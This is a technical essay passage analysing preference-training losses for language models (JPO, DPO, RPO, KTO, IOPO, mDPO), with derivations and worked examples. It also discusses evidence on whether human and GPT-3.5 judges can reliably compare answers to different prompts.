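When the prompts differ, a training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and of its prompt, and lowers both for the rejected pair. In the lists example, the model would become less likely both to produce the request for beach activities and to answer it with advice about sunscreen. This seems odd at first, since nothing is wrong with the request. Bansal and colleagues call the prompt term a correction factor but do not explain what it corrects.

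### What the loss aims at

Bansal and colleagues prove the reduction to DPO, but they do not work out which model minimises the loss when the prompts differ. The following derivation, which is not from their paper, repeats the steps behind DPO but treats the prompt and the answer as a single text that the model generates without any input.

Suppose the aim is to solve

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\big).$$

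DPO's objective takes the prompts as given and penalises changes to the answers. This one penalises changes to the joint distribution and lets the model choose the prompts too. The argument that gave the exact solution for answers now gives

$$p^*(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x,y}p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta) = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,Z(x).$$

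There is now one constant $Z$ for everything, equal to the average of the partition terms $Z(x)$ over the reference model's prompts. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every prompt and answer, so it cancels in the difference between any two prompt-and-answer pairs. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the JPO loss. JPO is thus DPO with an empty prompt and the original prompt moved into the answer.

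Adding up $p^*(x,y)$ over all the answers to a prompt gives the prompt's new probability, $p^*(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,Z(x)/Z$, or in logarithms

$$\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \log Z(x) - \log Z.$$

Dividing the joint probability by the prompt's probability gives the probability of an answer once the user has supplied the prompt:

$$\frac{p^*(x,y)}{p^*(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)} = \pi^*(y\mid x).$$

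DPO targets the same solution. The prompt term supplies the difference $\beta[\log Z(x_1)-\log Z(x_2)]$ that a DPO-style loss leaves out when the prompts differ. Training doesn't require calculating the partition terms, because it adjusts each prompt's probability to fit the judges' choices.

The earlier example had two equally good answers with log-ratios of 0.38 and 0.84. A loss without the prompt term predicted that a judge would prefer the first only 39% of the time. The logarithms of the two partition terms differ by 0.46. Adding this difference to the first log-ratio makes the two log-ratios equal, so the prediction becomes the correct 50%.

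### A check on two prompts

In the earlier example, prompt A's answers have rewards of 3 and 2, and prompt B's have rewards of 0 and −1. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference model assigns equal probability to the two prompts and to the two answers for each prompt. Each of the four prompt-and-answer pairs then starts with a joint probability of 0.25.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Joint probability under $p^*$ | Probability given the prompt |
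|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | better | 3 | 0.6964 | 0.731 |
| A | worse | 2 | 0.2562 | 0.269 |
| B | better | 0 | 0.0347 | 0.731 |
| B | worse | −1 | 0.0128 | 0.269 |

Prompt A's total probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.953, and B's falls to about 0.047. The partition terms give the same result, since $\log Z(A) - \log Z = 2.62 - 1.98 = 0.64$, which is the logarithm of $0.953/0.5$. Given either prompt, the better answer has a probability of 0.731, as it would under DPO.

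The probabilities of the prompts contain all the information about how A compares with B. The 0.047 doesn't affect the response a user gets after typing prompt B. An ideal model trained with JPO would therefore behave the same in conversation as one trained with DPO, so any advantage for JPO has to come from the ways real data and real training fall short of the ideal.

The prompt probabilities could still have other uses. In the example, each pair's joint log-ratio is its reward minus 1.98, which gives 1.02 and 0.02 for A's answers and −1.98 and −2.98 for B's. DPO's log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62 for both prompts, so they do not show that B's answers are worse than A's. In principle, after fixing one constant, a developer could use a JPO-trained model's log-ratios to withhold weak answers or filter a dataset. Bansal and colleagues did not test such uses.

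### Leaving out the prompt term

DPO software commonly masks the prompt, meaning it excludes the prompt's tokens from the loss. For example, the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's preference-training library describes the DPO loss as a sum over the log-likelihoods of the completion (the answer). Masking doesn't change the DPO loss because the prompt's contribution would cancel anyway.

In JPO, the prompt term $\Gamma_\theta$ doesn't cancel. Masking the prompts removes it and leaves a DPO-style loss on answers to different prompts, whose solution is no longer $\pi^*$.

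Suppose that, in the two-prompt example, judges compare each of A's answers with each of B's equally often and make no same-prompt comparisons, and that the model minimises the masked loss exactly. The model then gives A's better answer a probability of about 0.53 and B's better answer about 0.975, when both should be 0.731. The judges usually prefer A's answers, so the loss falls when A's answers become more likely and B's become less likely. But the probabilities of the two answers to a prompt must add up to one. Under that constraint, the loss is lowest when A's answers are almost equally likely and B's worse answer is very unlikely, which makes B's better answer almost certain. The model therefore learns hardly any preference between A's answers, although the judgements contain clear evidence about which is better.

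Same-prompt comparisons would reduce the error but not remove it. If they made up half the data, the two probabilities would be about 0.62 and 0.83.

It is unclear whether this problem affected the published experiments, because Bansal and colleagues say they used TRL's DPO code but not whether they changed it to score the prompts. If they kept the usual masking, they trained their models on a different loss from the one in their paper, closer to RPO's contrasts between answers to different prompts. Anyone trying to reproduce the results should first check how the released code treats prompt tokens. One way to include them in the loss is to leave the prompt field empty and put the prompt and answer together in the answer field.

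Scoring the prompts creates a different problem with this dataset. Since each prompt appears in the joint data with only one answer, a sufficiently flexible model could account for all the joint judgements by changing the probabilities of the prompts, while keeping its answers the same as the reference model's. This is easy with long prompts, because raising the log-probability of a 400-token Reddit post by 0.64 takes an average increase of less than 0.002 per token.

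Adding same-prompt comparisons would train the answers, but the joint comparisons might still affect only the prompts. For each prompt, the same-prompt comparison determines the difference between the two answers, and the joint comparisons determine only the pair's overall level relative to other prompts. In a model that could adjust every probability separately, the joint comparisons would therefore have no effect on the answers.

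Masking the prompts prevents the model from fitting the judgements through them, so the joint comparisons have to change the answers, though towards the wrong target. Bansal and colleagues trained a JPO model on joint comparisons alone, and it wrote better summaries than the model they started from, as measured by win rate, so the joint data clearly affected its answers. This could have happened because the code masked the prompts. It could also have happened with the prompts included, because a neural network uses the same parameters for prompts and answers and cannot easily change one without the other.

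### Conditions for reaching the optimum

The derivation of $p^*$ makes three assumptions that are doubtful here: that the comparisons cover every prompt and answer, that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

Full coverage means that chains of comparisons connect all the prompt-and-answer pairs, including at least two answers to any prompt on which the model is to learn a ranking. The joint data has only one answer to each prompt, and its comparisons don't connect all of those answers. For the summaries, Bansal and colleagues had 7,700 comparisons left after dropping ties, but linking 11,800 answers takes at least 11,799. The answers must therefore fall into at least 4,100 separate groups, and the joint data doesn't show how one group compares with another. The dialogue answers fall into at least 4,300 groups. Keeping the ties would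 have connected more answers, since a tie suggests that two rewards are close, but the loss can't use them.

The Bradley-Terry model requires each prompt-and-answer pair to have the same reward whatever it is compared with. Bansal and colleagues motivate joint comparisons partly with research in psychology and economics which found that people's valuations depend on context. If an answer's value changes with the alternative beside it, no single reward $r(x,y)$ can explain all the judgements. The research they cite in favour of collecting joint comparisons therefore also counts against their loss. The loss could still work well if context effects are small or average out over many pairs, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that.

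Exact optimisation would need a model that can adjust the probability of each prompt separately from the probabilities of its answers. Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B using LoRA, which freezes the model's roughly 7 billion original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They made ten passes through the summary data and five through the dialogue data. With so few trainable parameters, lowering the probability of a rejected Reddit post could also change how the model summarises it, since a summary reuses many of the post's words. It is hard to predict whether such side effects would improve or worsen the answers.

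A developer could avoid the prompt term by training a separate reward model on the joint comparisons and then using reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues mentioned this option in the first version of their paper but compared JPO only with methods that don't use a reward model.

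## Building cross-prompt pairs from labels already collected

Bansal and colleagues used a judge to label almost every joint comparison in their work. Derived cross-prompt pairs need no new judgments, because a program builds each one by pairing the winner of one same-prompt comparison with the loser of a comparison on a different prompt. Nobody has compared those two answers with each other, so the loser may be the better answer.

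### The contrast matrix in RPO

Yin and colleagues motivate RPO by pointing out that people often learn by comparing a success with a failure at a similar task. In their example, one prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and another asks why sunlight matters for plant growth. An answer that lost on the second prompt would probably also be a poor answer to the first, so they treat it as a useful contrast.

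RPO arranges the answers in a training batch as a matrix. Row $i$ holds the preferred answer to prompt $i$, and column $j$ holds the rejected answer to prompt $j$. Each cell has the score

$$s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \Delta_\theta(x_j,y_{l,j})\big],$$

where $\omega_{ij}$ is a weight. With $M$ preferred and $N$ rejected answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma(s_{ij}).$$

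A batch of eight prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, gives an 8-by-8 matrix of 64 contrasts. DPO uses only the eight on the diagonal, where both answers belong to the same prompt. If the data has no pairs, the matrix contrasts every preferred answer with every rejected one.

The formula scores each rejected answer under its own prompt, so the model is never trained to avoid giving the sunlight answer to the photosynthesis question, although the example suggests it would be.

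Yin and colleagues tried three ways of setting the weights. Uniform weighting gives every cell in a row the same weight, $1/N$. Diagonal weighting gives the same-prompt contrast a fixed weight $\alpha$ and divides the remaining weight equally among the other cells. Their main method sets the weights by how similar the prompts are. A small model turns each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

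The paper calls this cosine a distance and sets the weight proportional to $\exp(-\cos/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights vary. As printed, the formula gives the most weight to the least similar prompts. The code in the paper's appendix instead uses $1-\cos$ as the distance, which makes the weight rise with similarity. The table shows the difference for a batch of eight with $\tau = 0.5$, assuming one other prompt is fairly similar and six are unrelated.

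| Rejected answer comes from | Cosine | Weight with 1 − cosine | Weight as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | 1 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| The similar prompt | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Each of six unrelated prompts | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Even with the correct formula, the six unrelated prompts together receive 36% of the weight. A random batch of eight may contain no similar prompts, and then the other seven would share almost half the weight.

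### Ignoring the partition terms

Since the two prompts differ, the partition terms do not cancel. Keeping them would change the score to

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \Delta_\theta(x_j,y_{l,j}) + \log Z(x_i) - \log Z(x_j)\big].$$

Yin and colleagues give two reasons for leaving them out. Similar prompts should have similar partition terms, so the difference is small. For dissimilar prompts the difference may be large, but the weight is small and reduces its effect. (Their appendix writes $Z$ where the definition requires $\log Z$, which does not affect the argument.)

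However, the weight multiplies everything inside the bracket, so it shrinks the useful part of the score and the error by the same factor. A low weight makes the pair count for less in training, but it doesn't reduce the error relative to what the model should learn from the pair.

Prompts with similar wording can also have different partition terms, because $Z(x)$ depends on how good the reference model's own answers are. "What is 12 × 13?" and "What is 123,457 × 765,433?" would have similar embeddings, but a small model might nearly always get the first right and the second wrong. Yin and colleagues list the assumption that $Z(x)$ is constant as a limitation and suggest estimating $Z(x)$ with a neural network.

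### RPO's results

Yin and colleagues trained three models released in 2023 on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and also trained one of them on the Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. Yin and colleagues also ran the dialogue-trained Mistral-7B on the 805 general prompts of AlpacaEval2. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | Dialogue, LLaMA2-7B | Dialogue, LLaMA2-13B | Dialogue, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval2, Mistral-7B |
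|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7 | 63.3 | 72.3 | 48.8 | 30.8 |
| KTO | 67.8 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 39.5 | 15.1 |
| RPO, unpaired data | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 50.4 | 31.2 |
| RPO, paired data | 68.8 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 38.9 |

The unpaired version of RPO split each comparison into a preferred answer and a rejected answer and shuffled them, so a batch rarely contained both answers to a prompt. It beat DPO in four of the five columns, though only narrowly for summaries and AlpacaEval2. The labels still came from same-prompt comparisons, so these results do not show how RPO would do with data that never had pairs.

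Similarity weighting seems to matter. On Mistral-7B dialogues, uniform weighting scored 68.4% and diagonal weighting with $\alpha=0.8$ scored 69.9%, both below DPO's 72.3%. Yin and colleagues conclude that only related prompts make good contrasts. Computing similarity from both the prompt and the answer raised the dialogue score from 78.5% to 80.9% but lowered the AlpacaEval2 score from 38.9% to 35.5%.

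The dialogue and summary win rates come from only 256 test prompts each. On Mistral-7B dialogues, RPO has 201 wins and DPO has 185, a lead of about 1.6 standard errors if the two results are independent. Those results used a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most likely next token. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, the lead shrank from 6.3 points to 1.8 and 2.7. On summaries, RPO leads by three prompts. Its 8-point lead on AlpacaEval2 is more convincing because that benchmark has three times as many prompts.

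The LLaMA2-7B result in the table is also the best of nine combinations of embedding model and $\tau$, whose scores ranged from 65.2% to 68.8%. All nine beat DPO's 63.7%, so reporting the best one may exaggerate the gain but does not account for all of it.

RPO also scored higher with larger batches, which offer more contrasts. It scored 71.5% with two prompts on each processor, 74.6% with four or six, and 78.5% with eight. The DPO model used eight throughout, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more contrasts from that of a larger batch.

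### Where RPO's gain could come from

At the start of training on paired data, the cross-prompt contrasts add very little. The following analysis is not from the RPO paper. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so every $\Delta_\theta$ is zero and each contrast affects the model in proportion to its weight. Under uniform or diagonal weighting, the weights in every row and every column add up to one. Writing $\nabla$ for the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest, the total effect is proportional to

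$$\sum_{i,j}\omega_{ij}\big[\nabla\Delta_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\nabla\Delta_\theta(x_j,y_{l,j})\big] = \sum_i\big[\nabla\Delta_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\nabla\Delta_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the direction of DPO's first step. With similarity weights, the columns add up to one only approximately, so the match is approximate too. The methods diverge later because DPO stops changing a pair once the model ranks it confidently, while RPO's change to an answer also depends on how that answer scores against answers to other prompts.

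RPO's weights also multiply $\beta$ inside the logistic function, so a weight of 0.44 lowers the effective $\beta$ of a same-prompt contrast from 0.1 to 0.044. DPO improved as $\beta$ fell, from 58.6% at 0.8 to 64.9% at 0.5 and 72.3% at 0.1, and the paper reports no DPO result below 0.1. Some of RPO's advantage could therefore come from a lower effective $\beta$. Running DPO with $\beta$ at about 0.05 would test this.

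The results for uniform and diagonal weighting are some evidence against this explanation, because those schemes also lower $\beta$, yet did worse than DPO. But they lower it by very different amounts, to 0.08 for the same-prompt contrast under diagonal weighting and to 0.0125 under uniform weighting with a batch of eight. The uniform run also may not have used $1/N$, since the code in the appendix gives every cell a weight of 1 when it receives no embeddings.

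### When a derived label is false

An answer that lost on an easy prompt can be better than an answer that won on a hard one. In the earlier two-prompt example, prompt A's answers have rewards of 3 and 2, and prompt B's have rewards of 0 and −1. RPO would label B's better answer as preferred to A's worse answer, but a judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model would disagree with that label 88% of the time. RPO would also label A's better answer as preferred to B's worse answer, and the judge would agree with that label 98% of the time.

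Such errors occur even if all prompts are equally hard. If two answers to each of two prompts are ranked together, both answers to the first prompt will rank below both answers to the second in one case out of six, so the first prompt's winner will be worse than the second prompt's loser. Differences between prompts make this more common. If they account for 26% of the variance in quality, as in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's analysis of HelpSteer ratings, about 22% of derived labels would be false. If they account for three quarters, as in Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data, about a third would be. These estimates assume that quality follows a normal distribution and that the original labels are correct. Choosing similar prompts would lower the rate only to the extent that their answers are also similar in quality.

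A label that is wrong as a joint judgement can still train the model correctly. When RPO contrasts the better answer to prompt B with the worse answer to prompt A, it makes the first more likely and the second less likely, and both changes are improvements.

In the two-prompt example, suppose judges make only same-prompt comparisons, a program derives cross-prompt pairs from them, and the model trains on the derived pairs alone, with $\beta=1$ and no weights. The model then gives the better answer a probability of 0.88 on both prompts. This is overconfident, since the correct value is 0.731, but the model still ranks the answers correctly and treats the two prompts alike. Training on genuine joint judgements with the same loss gave 0.53 for A and 0.975 for B. Those judgements, unlike the derived labels, contain information about the difference between the prompts, and the model had to distort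 its answers to account for it.

The overconfidence arises because a derived pair favours a better answer over a worse one only when both original judges picked the better answer, which happens 53% of the time, and does the opposite when both picked the worse answer, which happens 7% of the time. The remaining pairs contrast two better answers or two worse answers, and their effects cancel out. The odds are therefore 7.4 to 1, the square of the 2.7 to 1 odds for a single judgement.

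False labels would do more harm in a reward model used to filter answers across prompts, because they would train it to score B's better answer above A's worse one. A reward model trained to classify single answers as preferred or rejected has the same weakness.

### KTO and a baseline shared by all prompts

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) bases its method for single labelled answers on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people decide under risk. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point $z_0$. A gain of size $d$ has value $d^{\alpha}$, and a loss of the same size has value $-\lambda d^{\alpha}$.

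Experiments with monetary gambles gave median values of $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these values, gaining \$100 is worth about 57.5, while losing \$100 is worth about −129.5. This stronger reaction to losses is called loss aversion.

The power function made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function. Separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers take the place of $\lambda$. KTO first computes

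$$g(x,y) = \beta\Delta_\theta(x,y) - z_0, \qquad z_0 = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x')\big)\big].$$

With equal weights, a desirable answer adds $1-\sigma(g)$ to the loss and an undesirable one adds $1-\sigma(-g)$. Moving desirable answers above $z_0$ and undesirable ones below it lowers the loss.

In KTO, the baseline $z_0$ plays the role that the rejected answer plays in DPO. The derivation starts from the divergence on a single prompt, but the loss uses an average over prompts. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, also describes the baseline as an average over all the prompts in the dataset. An answer about cooking and an answer about tax law are therefore compared with the same baseline, which is why Bansal and colleagues describe KTO as an implicit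 comparison across prompts.

The comparison is partly relative to the prompt. Under the best model, as in DPO, $\beta\Delta_\theta(x,y)$ equals $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$, so it measures an answer against what the reference model usually achieves on that prompt. In the two-prompt example, the better answer to each prompt has a log-ratio of 0.38 and the worse one −0.62, one above and one below the baseline of 0.11. KTO can therefore fit the labels if they mark the better answer to each prompt as desirable and the worse one as undesirable.

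Real users might approve of both of A's answers and reject both of B's. Those labels would be correct about quality, but the model cannot make both answers to A more likely, because A has no other answers to take probability from. Real prompts have many possible answers, so KTO could make both of B's answers less likely and shift probability to others that nobody has labelled. It could also make a mediocre answer to an easy question more likely and the best available answer to a hard one less likely. Labels from same-prompt comparisons avoid this problem, but KTO's main practical appeal is that it can use labels from other sources.

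*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) concludes that a method that trains on single answers has to learn the prompt term, because there is no second answer to cancel it. The method must therefore estimate an extra quantity for every prompt, which KTO avoids by using one baseline for all prompts.

The shape of KTO's loss limits the damage from wrong labels. The effect of an example is proportional to $\sigma(g)\sigma(-g)$, which is 0.25 at the baseline, where $g$ is 0, and only 0.018 when $g$ is 4 or −4. A label that strongly contradicts the model's current preference therefore has little effect on training, whereas DPO makes its largest corrections on the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. But KTO may also learn little from correct labels on difficult examples.

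### KTO's results

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each same-prompt comparison into two labelled answers and report that KTO then matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable answers. They say its success does not depend on taking the labels from a preference dataset.

An earlier experiment in the same paper supports the idea that explicit pairs are not essential. The researchers trained Pythia and Llama models with a simplified version of PPO that gave preferred answers a reward of 1 and rejected answers −1. This method did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. But for models of up to 7 billion parameters, neither method improved much on supervised fine-tuning, so their similar results at those sizes are weak evidence that pairs are unnecessary.

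In Yin and colleagues' tests, KTO beat DPO by 8 points on LLaMA2-13B dialogues and lost by 11 on Mistral-7B. Much of the Mistral-7B gap came from the choice of $\beta$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 put KTO slightly ahead, at 65.2% against 64.9%, though both were well below DPO's best result. Developers still use KTO's single labels; *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on them to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

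### Keeping the answer and changing the prompt

A developer can also create a pair by editing the prompt so that a good answer no longer fits it. If an answer has 90 words and the prompt asks for fewer than 100, changing the limit to 50 makes the answer too long. The edit determines the label, and differences in topic and difficulty are small because the two prompts are otherwise the same.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, short for input-output preference optimization, used this idea to train models on instructions with several constraints. They argue that a model which only compares answers to a fixed instruction has trouble noticing its finer details. They built their data from about 119,000 instructions, with an average of 4.4 constraints each:

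1. They started with an instruction $x_1$ and an answer $y_1$ that satisfied all its constraints.
2. Qwen2-72B-Instruct added, deleted or revised constraints to produce a new instruction $x_2$ that $y_1$ should fail.
3. The same model wrote an answer $y_2$ to $x_2$ and scored it, and they kept only answers with full marks.
4. The model then checked whether the four combinations of instruction and answer made sense.

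The IOPO loss treats the two matching combinations as a group that should beat the two mismatched ones. Zhang and colleagues write it as a mixture of preferences over answers and preferences over instructions. The terms simplify to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x_1,y_1)-\Delta_\theta(x_1,y_2)\big]+\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x_2,y_2)-\Delta_\theta(x_2,y_1)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

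Each bracket compares two answers to the same prompt, so the partition terms cancel exactly. IOPO is therefore DPO on two same-prompt pairs, except that it adds the two differences before applying the logistic function. The comparison of instructions contributes nothing beyond those two pairs.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on their own benchmark and three others, including IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. They also trained versions on only the same-prompt pairs or only the changed-prompt pairs from the IOPO data. They trained the plain DPO model on different data, using Qwen2-72B-Instruct to make the rejected answers deliberately worse. The table gives the strict IFEval accuracy and the average over all eight measures, in percent.

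| Training | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on separate data | 52.7 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Same-prompt pairs from IOPO data | 56.7 | 65.2 | 77.9 | 70.6 |
| Changed-prompt pairs from IOPO data | 55.1 | 64.6 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 72.0 |

Ordinary same-prompt training on IOPO's pairs achieves a little under half of IOPO's average advantage over DPO, so that part of the advantage comes from the data. On IFEval with Llama-3.1-8B, the data accounts for 6.4 points of the 6.7-point advantage. The changed-prompt pairs did almost as well as the same-prompt pairs, although their loss ignores the partition terms. With nearly identical prompts and the same underlying texts, the choice of pairing made little difference.

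The rest of the advantage is harder to explain, given how similar the losses are. It may arise because some of the constructed labels are false. Deleting a constraint cannot make a compliant answer fail, because the answer still meets the constraints that remain. Qwen2-72B-Instruct was nevertheless prompted to make answers fail this way for about a third of the instructions, and people did not check the training data. If such cases passed the model's check, $y_1$ could be a good answer to $x_2$, and the label that ranks it below $y_2$ would be unreliable. The other pair would still be sound if $y_2$ broke the constraint that $x_1$ has and $x_2$ lacks. IOPO only needs the sum of the two differences to be positive, so it can tolerate a bad pair if the other is good, whereas DPO would train on each pair separately. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

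IOPO also used about twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO. A version that needs less computation omits half of the terms. This leaves a difference in partition terms uncancelled, but the version scored only 0.48 points lower on average.

### Changing the image

This kind of contrast is especially important for models that answer questions about images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny on 10,000 comparisons, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test of how often a model makes things up about an image. Even the version trained with images had apparently learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones by their text alone.

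Their method, mDPO, adds a loss that keeps the question $q$ and the preferred answer $y_w$ the same and replaces the original image $m_w$ with a worse one, $m_l$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(m_w,q,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(m_l,q,y_w)\big]\Big).$$

One loss in mDPO compares an image with a random crop of it, which is treated as the worse image. The text is the same for both, so the model can only lower this loss by using the image. mDPO also includes the usual DPO loss and an anchor term that discourages the preferred answer from becoming less likely than it was under the reference model.

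For Bunny, the MMHalBench score rose from 2.28 with DPO to 2.96 with mDPO, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the share of answers with invented content fell from 56% to 42%. The gains were smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-v1.5, whose score rose from 2.14 to 2.39 while its share of answers with invented content fell from 65% to 54%. Removing the image loss from mDPO lowered Bunny's score somewhat more (to 2.36) than removing the anchor did (to 2.50). Bunny improved most on questions that contain a false claim about the image, where its score rose from 1.50 to 4.17.

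Part of the reduction in errors may come from the models mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, a benchmark that lists the objects in each image, the share of those objects that Bunny mentioned fell from 74.1% with DPO to 67.4% with mDPO. LLaVA's share fell from 55.1% to 52.4%.

The choice of the worse image affects how informative the label is and how likely it is to be true. Wang and colleagues found that using a random image as the worse one led to invented objects in 40.7% of answers on another benchmark, compared with 27.0% for their default crop. A random image is too easy to tell apart from the original, but a crop can make the label false, because an answer that says "a dog" is still correct if the crop contains the dog. *CHiP* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Cropped or moderately blurred images worked better than black or random ones, while images with too little added noise were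 so close to the original that the label became ambiguous.

The image loss also leaves out the difference between two partition terms, one for each image. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises mDPO-style methods for this omission and shows that the missing terms would change the size of the training steps. They would matter most when the model behaves very differently on the two images. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), published a few months later, still keeps the answer fixed, varies the image and drops the partition term. IOPO's design would remove the problem if someone also wrote a correct answer for the second image, because each image would then appear on both sides of the comparison. The model would also learn what to say about the second image, rather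 than only what not to say, as in mDPO.

*IRIS* (2026) returns to same-prompt comparisons. It samples several answers to one image and question, scores them, and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The partition terms cancel, but the loss no longer forces the model to use the image, so the scores have to be higher for answers that describe the image correctly.

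## Whether people and AI judges can compare answers to different prompts

Derived pairs don't need a judge, but some of their labels are false. Having a judge compare the two answers would fix this only if judges can do so reliably. The most direct evidence comes from the JPO paper, for which Bansal and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons from people and about 50,000 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, some same-prompt and some joint.

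### The question in each format

The human annotators were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, mostly from the US and Canada, who had passed a qualification test. For same-prompt comparisons, their instructions were to "decide which response is better for each example". For joint comparisons, they were to "decide which response is better for the posed instruction", with the example of judging whether response A summarises paragraph A better than response B summarises paragraph B.

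Bansal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo less guidance than the human annotators. For joint comparisons, they showed it two instructions with one output each and asked which response was better, in the same words they used for same-prompt comparisons. They did not tell it to judge each output against its own instruction, although their paper describes the task that way. Unlike the human forms, the prompt had no tie option, so a tie from GPT-3.5 Turbo means only that its choice changed when the order was reversed.

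### How often judges agreed

The table gives the agreement rates for each format.

| Data | Format | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Same-prompt | 69% | 63% |
| Reddit summaries | Joint | 62% | 60% |
| Helpful dialogue | Same-prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
| Helpful dialogue | Joint | 68.8% | 71% |

Agreement was lower for joint comparisons in all four cases, though only slightly for dialogue. Bansal and colleagues report that average agreement between people was 69.5% for same-prompt comparisons and 68% for joint ones. The first figure matches their table, but the two joint figures there average 65.4%, so the drop was about 4 points rather than 1.5.

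Nearly all of that reduction comes from the summaries. If each row of the table had 500 human comparisons, the 7-point gap for summaries would be about 2.3 standard errors, and the gap for dialogue could easily be due to chance.

Raw agreement also understates the difference, because two people who choose at random between two options agree half the time. Agreement on the summaries fell from 19 points above chance to 12. Ties could make the fall steeper. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an earlier study of feedback formats, gave half credit when only one of two judges called a tie. Under that rule, with 30% ties, random judges would agree about 55% of the time, and joint comparisons of summaries would keep about half of the agreement above chance.

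The drop in agreement on summaries suggests that joint comparisons were harder to make. An annotator has to read two Reddit posts instead of one, and can no longer check both summaries against the same facts. Otherwise, joint comparisons should if anything produce more agreement, because differences between prompts add to the differences between answers, and judges find larger gaps in quality easier to call. The format made little difference for dialogue, perhaps because most of those prompts are short questions.

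The results were more mixed when GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each comparison in both orders. For summaries, it made the same choice both times in 61% of same-prompt comparisons and 65% of joint ones. For dialogue, the figures were 73% and 66%. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Consistency is not evidence that the judge answered the right question, since a judge that always favoured the longer answer would score 100%.

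### What a decisive judgement is worth

Bansal and colleagues next looked at joint comparisons in which both answers had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost. Judges picked a winner 71% of the time and called a tie in the other 29%. The paper takes this as a sign that judges had valid preferences that same-prompt comparisons did not capture.

One of its examples starts with a dog that scratches a lot but has no fleas:

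- Answer A calls fleas the most likely cause, mentions that there are other possibilities, and suggests seeing a vet.
- Answer B suggests that the dog's skin may be dry and recommends a bath.

An annotator preferred A because it gave possible causes and suggested the vet, and did not mention that the owner had already ruled out fleas. Another prompt asks for chili recipes:

- Answer C asks what kind of chili the user wants.
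- Answer D declines, saying it has no experience in cooking and has been programmed to answer questions about cooking.

Here the annotator preferred C because D contradicts itself, so D, like B, lost its same-prompt comparison. In the joint comparison, the annotator preferred B because it answers its question and D does not. This judgement is sensible and contains information that the two same-prompt labels lack.

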